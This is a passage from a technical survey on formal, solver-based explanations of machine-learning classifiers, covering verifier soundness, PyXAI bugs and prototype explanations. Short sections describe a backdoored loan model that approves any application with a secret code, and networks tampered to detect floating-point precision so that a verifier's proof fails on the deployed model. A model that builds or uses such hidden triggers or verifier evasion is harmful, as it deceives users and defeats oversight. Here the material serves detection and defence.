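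Sample-based explanations can also contradict each other. For the third input, $\{c\}$ is sufficient on the sample because no other listed input has $c = 0$. Together, the two explanations imply that (1,1,0) is both positive and negative. This can't happen with true abductive explanations, since the model gives each input only one class. Rare values make the problem worse. If every applicant in a dataset has a different income, each applicant's income alone is sufficient on the sample.

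Finding the smallest sample-based explanation is still NP-hard. For each listed input with a different class, the explanation must include at least one feature where that input differs from $v$, so finding the smallest explanation is a minimum hitting set problem. Marques-Silva describes using logic solvers for this and acknowledges that sample-based explanations have drawbacks.

### Training networks to explain themselves

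Another option is to train a network so that explanations come with its predictions. In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, which Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues proposed in 2022, a program called Merlin selects a few features of the input, and a classifier called Arthur predicts the class from those features alone.

If we trained only Merlin and Arthur, they could develop a code. For example, Merlin could show a pixel of sky for every dog and a pixel of grass for every cat, and Arthur would always be right even though the pixels are not evidence of either animal. Training therefore includes an adversary, Morgana, who selects features that lead Arthur to the wrong class. She can show him the sky in a picture of a cat, which breaks the code. Arthur can also decline to answer.

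Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues prove a lower bound on how reliably Merlin's features indicate the true class, again on average over the data. The bound depends on Arthur's measurable error rates with Merlin and with Morgana, on how good Morgana is at finding misleading features compared with Merlin, and on how features are correlated in the data. The guarantee applies to a classifier trained in this way, not to a network a bank already uses.

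Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) trained networks to output a set of features along with each prediction. Training rewards small sets that preserve the prediction when the network receives only those features. The user gets an explanation without a search, but training alone doesn't guarantee that the set is sufficient for a new input. If "sufficient" means that the class stays the same when the other features take one fixed replacement value, running the network once more is enough to check the set. If the other features can take any value in a range, checking the set still requires a verifier and is as hard as for any other network.

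## How far does a logical guarantee reach, and how can it fail?

The proof behind an unrestricted abductive explanation covers every input that matches the fixed features, including inputs that nobody will ever submit. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, so there are about $10^{1888}$ possible images, and nearly all of them look like static. If even one of these matches the fixed pixels and the network classifies it differently, the explanation has to fix more pixels.

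### Leaving out impossible inputs

We can avoid this by considering only inputs that satisfy known constraints. If $D(x)$ means that $x$ satisfies them, a set $S$ is sufficient under the constraints if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb F:\quad \Big(D(x) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

The deletion algorithm still works, but the solver must now search for counterexamples that satisfy $D$. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) counts this as an advantage of solver-based methods, because it makes the constraints explicit and checkable.

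Take the bank that approves loans with the threshold unit $2a + b + c - 2.5$, where $a$ means a sufficient income, $b$ a clean credit record and $c$ an existing account. Suppose its website turns away anyone who has neither a clean record nor an account. That rules out (0,0,0) and (1,0,0). For an approved applicant at (1,1,1), the explanations become shorter:

| Inputs considered | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
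|---|---|---|
| all 8 combinations | $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ | $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ |
| the 6 that pass the website | $\{a\}$ | $\{a\}$ |

Adding constraints can only remove counterexamples, so every set that was sufficient before is still sufficient. But the new explanation $\{a\}$ is correct only while the website enforces the constraint. If the website lets through an applicant with the input (1,0,0), the model refuses her despite her sufficient income. The longer explanation $\{a,b\}$ would still be correct.

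How much we can rely on a constraint depends on where it comes from. Some constraints are certain, such as that anyone over 30 is also over 5. A pattern found in 1,000 random records is less certain because, like an anchor, it may have exceptions outside the sample.

Under constraints, an explanation can also include features that the model doesn't use. Suppose two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in real data, and a network outputs $x_1$. Under the constraint $x_1 = x_2$, both $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ are abductive explanations, because fixing either feature determines the output. Without the constraint, only $\{x_1\}$ is. So an explanation under constraints depends on both the model and the data, and a reader who doesn't know the constraints can't separate the two.

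### How the radius decides the explanation

A distance restriction is also a constraint on the inputs, but here the user chooses how strict it is. This is why the threshold unit had different explanations at (1,1,1) for limits of 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The exact turning points are:

| Largest change allowed per feature | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|
| below 0.375 | the empty set |
| from 0.375 to just below 0.5 | $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$ and $\{c\}$ |
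| from 0.5 to just below 0.75 | $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ |
| from 0.75 to 1 | $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ |

Every row has the same model and prediction, so anyone can get a short or even empty explanation by choosing a small enough radius. Explanation sizes are comparable only at the same radius.

The radii in experiments on images are small. A change of 0.05 in an MNIST pixel is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps between black and white. If a single free pixel turns from white to black, the guarantee no longer covers the image.

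### Inputs unlike the training data

Some critics of feature attribution object that it describes only how a model treats individual inputs, so we can't learn much from it about inputs far from the ones we already have. They suspect we could learn as much by running the model on a test set.

The objection applies to distance-restricted explanations. A photograph from a new camera can easily differ from the explained one by more than the radius, and then the guarantee doesn't cover it.

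Unrestricted explanations, by contrast, hold for the whole input space. Marques-Silva calls them "localized" because we still compute each one for a single input. Suppose someone has tampered with a loan model so that it approves every application with a secret code in the notes field. A test set of ordinary applications wouldn't reveal this. But if the model refuses an applicant, changing only the notes can reverse the decision. This makes the notes field a necessary feature, so it appears in every abductive explanation of the refusal. If the solver searches for a counterexample in which only the notes change, it will find a working code.

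Conversely, if $\{\text{income}, \text{debt}\}$ is an abductive explanation of her refusal, the network refuses every applicant with the same income and debt, whatever codes the other fields contain. This guarantee covers inputs that no test set contains.

However, the guarantee covers only inputs that match the fixed values. For the congressman's voting record, a rule that fixed three of the 16 votes covered an eighth of all possible records, most of which probably never occurred. An explanation that fixes hundreds of pixels in a photograph covers almost no other photographs. So for images, the objection is largely right in practice, even when the explanation has no radius.

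Constraints can also hide the secret code. If the bank limits the solver to notes that appear in its training data, the solver never tries the code, and $\{\text{income}, \text{debt}\}$ may become sufficient. Leaving out unlikely inputs makes explanations shorter, but an attacker may choose one of those inputs.

### The network in the proof and the network in use

A verifier usually proves something about a network computed with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call the exact version the theoretical model and the rounded version the deployed network. They argue that all the state-of-the-art verifiers they know of give guarantees only for the theoretical model.

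Rounding can make the result of an addition depend on the order of the terms and on the precision. When a computer rounds down in double precision, $(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53}$ gives 0, but $(2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1$ gives 1. The expression $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

An attacker can use this to detect which hardware or software is running the network. For example, let $d = (2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ and add the term $3(d - 1)$ to the threshold unit's score. In exact arithmetic, $d$ is 1 and the term disappears, so $\{a,b\}$ is still an abductive explanation at (1,1,1). In single precision, $d$ is 0 and the score drops by 3. Since the original score is never above 1.5, the deployed unit classifies every input as negative, and the rule fails even though its proof in exact arithmetic was correct.

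Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already presented inputs showing that two verifiers were unsound. Szász and colleagues say that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision, which their own attack doesn't require.

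Many verifiers account for rounding by using interval arithmetic and rounding the ends of each interval outwards. This isn't enough if the deployed network adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. In double precision, a verifier that computes $(2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1$ gets an interval that contains only 1. The deployed network might instead compute $(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53}$ and get 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier also uses the second order, $2^{53} + 1$ becomes the interval from $2^{53}$ to $2^{53} + 2$, and the result is the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both answers.

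Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic always bounds the exact sum. It also bounds the deployed result if we know which order of addition gives the lowest or highest value. But there are about 34 million ways to add ten numbers, and on parallel hardware the order can change from one run to the next.

The guarantee carries over to the deployed network if the margin is large enough. For example, if the proof shows that the score is at least 0.5 for every matching input, and we know that the deployed network's score always differs from the theoretical one by less than 0.5, then the deployed network gives the same class. Rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually much smaller than 0.5, but in the tampered threshold unit the difference was 3. The problem is therefore most serious when the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive its users. Szász and colleagues mention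 fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, since its rounding errors can have a known bound.

Contrastive explanations avoid this problem if we run the solver's counterexample on the deployed network.

### Checking the verifier's proof

The verifier may also contain bugs. If it wrongly reports a counterexample, the explanation becomes longer than necessary but stays true. If it wrongly reports a proof, the explanation may be false.

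One remedy is to prove that the verifier's method is correct. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) does this for methods that compute bounds on neurons. The proof has to hold for every possible network, since a method that is sound for one architecture may not be for another. The proof covers only the method's mathematics, so the program that implements it could still have bugs.

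Another remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a simpler program, called a proof checker, can check. Marabou, the verifier that VeriX+ and *FAME* use, can produce such proofs. But *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so users have to trust it too. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a later checker as the first certified checker for neural network verification. It is written in a language that also lets programmers prove the checker correct.

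The proofs can be extremely large, and verifiers have to switch off some of their optimizations to produce them. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this by proving the property for a simplified network and separately proving that the simplification is valid. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary proof steps, which made proofs 37–82% smaller on average, but the verifier took 7–20% longer.

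To check an abductive explanation, we need one proof that the final set of features is sufficient and one counterexample for each fixed feature, showing that we can't free it. Because sufficiency is monotone, these counterexamples establish that the set is minimal, so we don't need a proof for every query in the deletion algorithm. An explanation with 224 pixels needs one proof and 224 images, and anyone can check the images by running the network.

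### Bugs in an explainer

PyXAI is a Python library that explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues describe its explanations as faithful because the library works with the model itself. In 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported that some of these explanations were wrong. They checked separately whether each abductive explanation was sufficient and whether it was minimal.

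PyXAI's developers confirmed one bug in their reply, *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*. In a random forest with two classes, each tree votes for a class, and PyXAI handled ties incorrectly. Suppose a forest has four trees and a tie counts as negative. A set of features that guarantees only two positive votes doesn't guarantee a positive prediction, but a program that counts ties as positive will report that it does. The developers think such cases are infrequent in practice. They fixed the bug, and PyXAI's *Release Notes* list the fix under version 1.1.1.

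The developers attribute most of the other mismatches to a difference in definitions. In their example, a forest decides whether a patient can receive a medication. The answer is yes if the patient is over 5 and is either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the usual definition gives one abductive explanation, her age, and the rule is "age 25". PyXAI instead looks for minimal sets of the conditions that the forest tests, and finds two:

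- over 5 and at most 30
- over 5 and unvaccinated

By the usual definition, the second explanation isn't minimal, because it uses two features when age alone is enough. But it is sufficient, and it applies to unvaccinated patients of any age over 5. A doctor could also notice that both rules allow the medication for young children, which the rule "age 25" doesn't reveal. So an explanation can be correct by one definition and incorrect by another, and users need to know which definition a tool uses.

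When an explanation is built from conditions, it needs constraints on which conditions can occur together. For an unvaccinated patient aged 40, the forest's answer would change if "over 5" became false while "over 30" stayed true, but no such patient can exist. PyXAI lets users add a "theory" that rules out impossible combinations. Its developers say that using the theory removes the incorrect contrastive explanations in their critics' examples. They don't report how many mismatches remain under their own definitions, so it is hard to judge how much of the criticism they have answered.

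### Explainers with machine-checked proofs

For some simple models, researchers have proved that the explainer itself is correct. In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, Hurault and Marques-Silva used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify algorithms that explain monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never leads to a lower class. They then extracted a working program from the proofs, which avoids the mistakes people make when translating an algorithm into code. They also showed that the algorithms work for a larger family called stable classifiers. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) addresses how to list the explanations of monotonic classifiers.

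Monotonic classifiers are a good place to start building certified explainers because checking a set of features takes only two runs of the classifier and no solver. One run sets the free features to their lowest values, and the other sets them to their highest. Neural networks are not monotonic in general, so a certified explainer for them would also need a verifier whose results we can trust.

### Too long, or too many

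A correct explanation can still be of little use to a reader. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) argue that pixels are the wrong level of abstraction for people. A list of 200 pixel values guarantees the class, but a reader can't easily tell what those pixels have in common or recognize another image that matches them.

Several explanations of one prediction can also be equally valid. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small decision tree with four yes/no features. At the input (0,0,1,1), one abductive explanation is the first and fourth features, and the other is the third and fourth. Each explanation covers four of the 16 possible inputs, and together they cover six. Someone who sees only the first explanation can't predict the class of the two inputs that only the second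 covers.

The problem is worse for the model with 20 pairs of features, where one prediction had about a million explanations. Each leaves out 20 features that matter just as much as the 20 it includes.

An applicant who cares about one feature, such as her postcode, can ask for the deletion algorithm to test it first. If the algorithm frees the postcode, her other features were enough for the refusal. But the postcode may still appear in another explanation, as with Susan's hometown.

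### Explanations in terms of prototypes

Soria and colleagues try to make explanations easier to read by replacing pixels with prototypes, which are typical parts of training images, such as a bird's beak. They use ProtoPNet, a type of network that compares parts of an image with these prototypes. Each prototype has an activation that measures how closely it resembles the best-matching part of the image. A linear layer computes the class scores from the activations.

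ProtoPNet explains a prediction by listing the prototypes with the highest activations, but these may not be sufficient. Soria and colleagues give an example with two classes of penguin and five prototypes:

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2. Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 3. Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
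| 4. Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 5. Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. With one prototype, the explanation is that the royal's beak has an activation of 8 and no other activation is higher. If the activations of the emperor's beak and neck patch rise to 6 and 7, the explanation still applies, but the emperor's score rises to 137 and the network predicts an emperor penguin.

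To find a sufficient explanation, we can add prototypes in order of activation and check the worst case each time. With $a_j$ for the activation of prototype $j$, the royal's lead over the emperor is

$$-10a_1 - 10a_2 - 2a_3 + 10a_4 + 15a_5.$$

If we fix only $a_4 = 8$, the other activations can be anything from 0 to 8, and the lead can fall to −96. If we also fix $a_2 = 3$, the remaining activations can't exceed 3. The lead is then at least $-30 - 30 - 6 + 80 + 0 = 14$, so the prediction is guaranteed. The second prototype is evidence for an emperor penguin, but it belongs in the explanation because it limits how active the remaining prototypes can be.

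This calculation needs no solver, because the last layer is linear. The guarantee covers any image whose activations meet the conditions, not only those within some radius. However, checking whether an image meets them requires running most of the network, and computing the class then takes only one more linear layer. The explanation is therefore more useful for understanding what settled the decision than for predicting the class of new images.

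The guarantee also doesn't ensure that an activation means what its label suggests. The penguin prototypes' names are only there to help the reader and don't come from training. An image without a royal penguin's beak might still activate the fourth prototype strongly. A small change to the pixels might change the activations enough that the explanation no longer applies.

Soria and colleagues also developed a second kind of explanation, which fixes the similarity between one part of the image and one prototype. The distances between prototypes then limit how similar that part can be to the other prototypes. If the part is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the triangle inequality implies that the part's distance from the second is between 4 and 6.

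They trained one network on each of seven image datasets. The table gives the average size of the explanations on three of them:

| Dataset | Prototypes, correct predictions | Prototypes, incorrect predictions | Pairs by triangle inequality, correct | Pairs by triangle inequality, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992 | 31,634 |
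| CUB200 (birds) | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |

On every dataset except MNIST, guaranteeing a prediction took more than ten prototypes on average. ProtoPNet's original explanations list a fixed number of prototypes, and Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of these explanations were misleading for the networks they tested. Sufficient explanations therefore didn't become short when prototypes replaced pixels. Soria and colleagues acknowledge that explanations with thousands of components are too large for people to use.

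For incorrect predictions on CUB200, the explanations contained all 98,000 possible pairs, so they did not identify which pairs mattered. In every dataset whose sample included incorrect predictions, the explanations for those predictions were larger than for correct ones. Soria and colleagues suggest that size could still serve as a warning that a prediction is uncertain.
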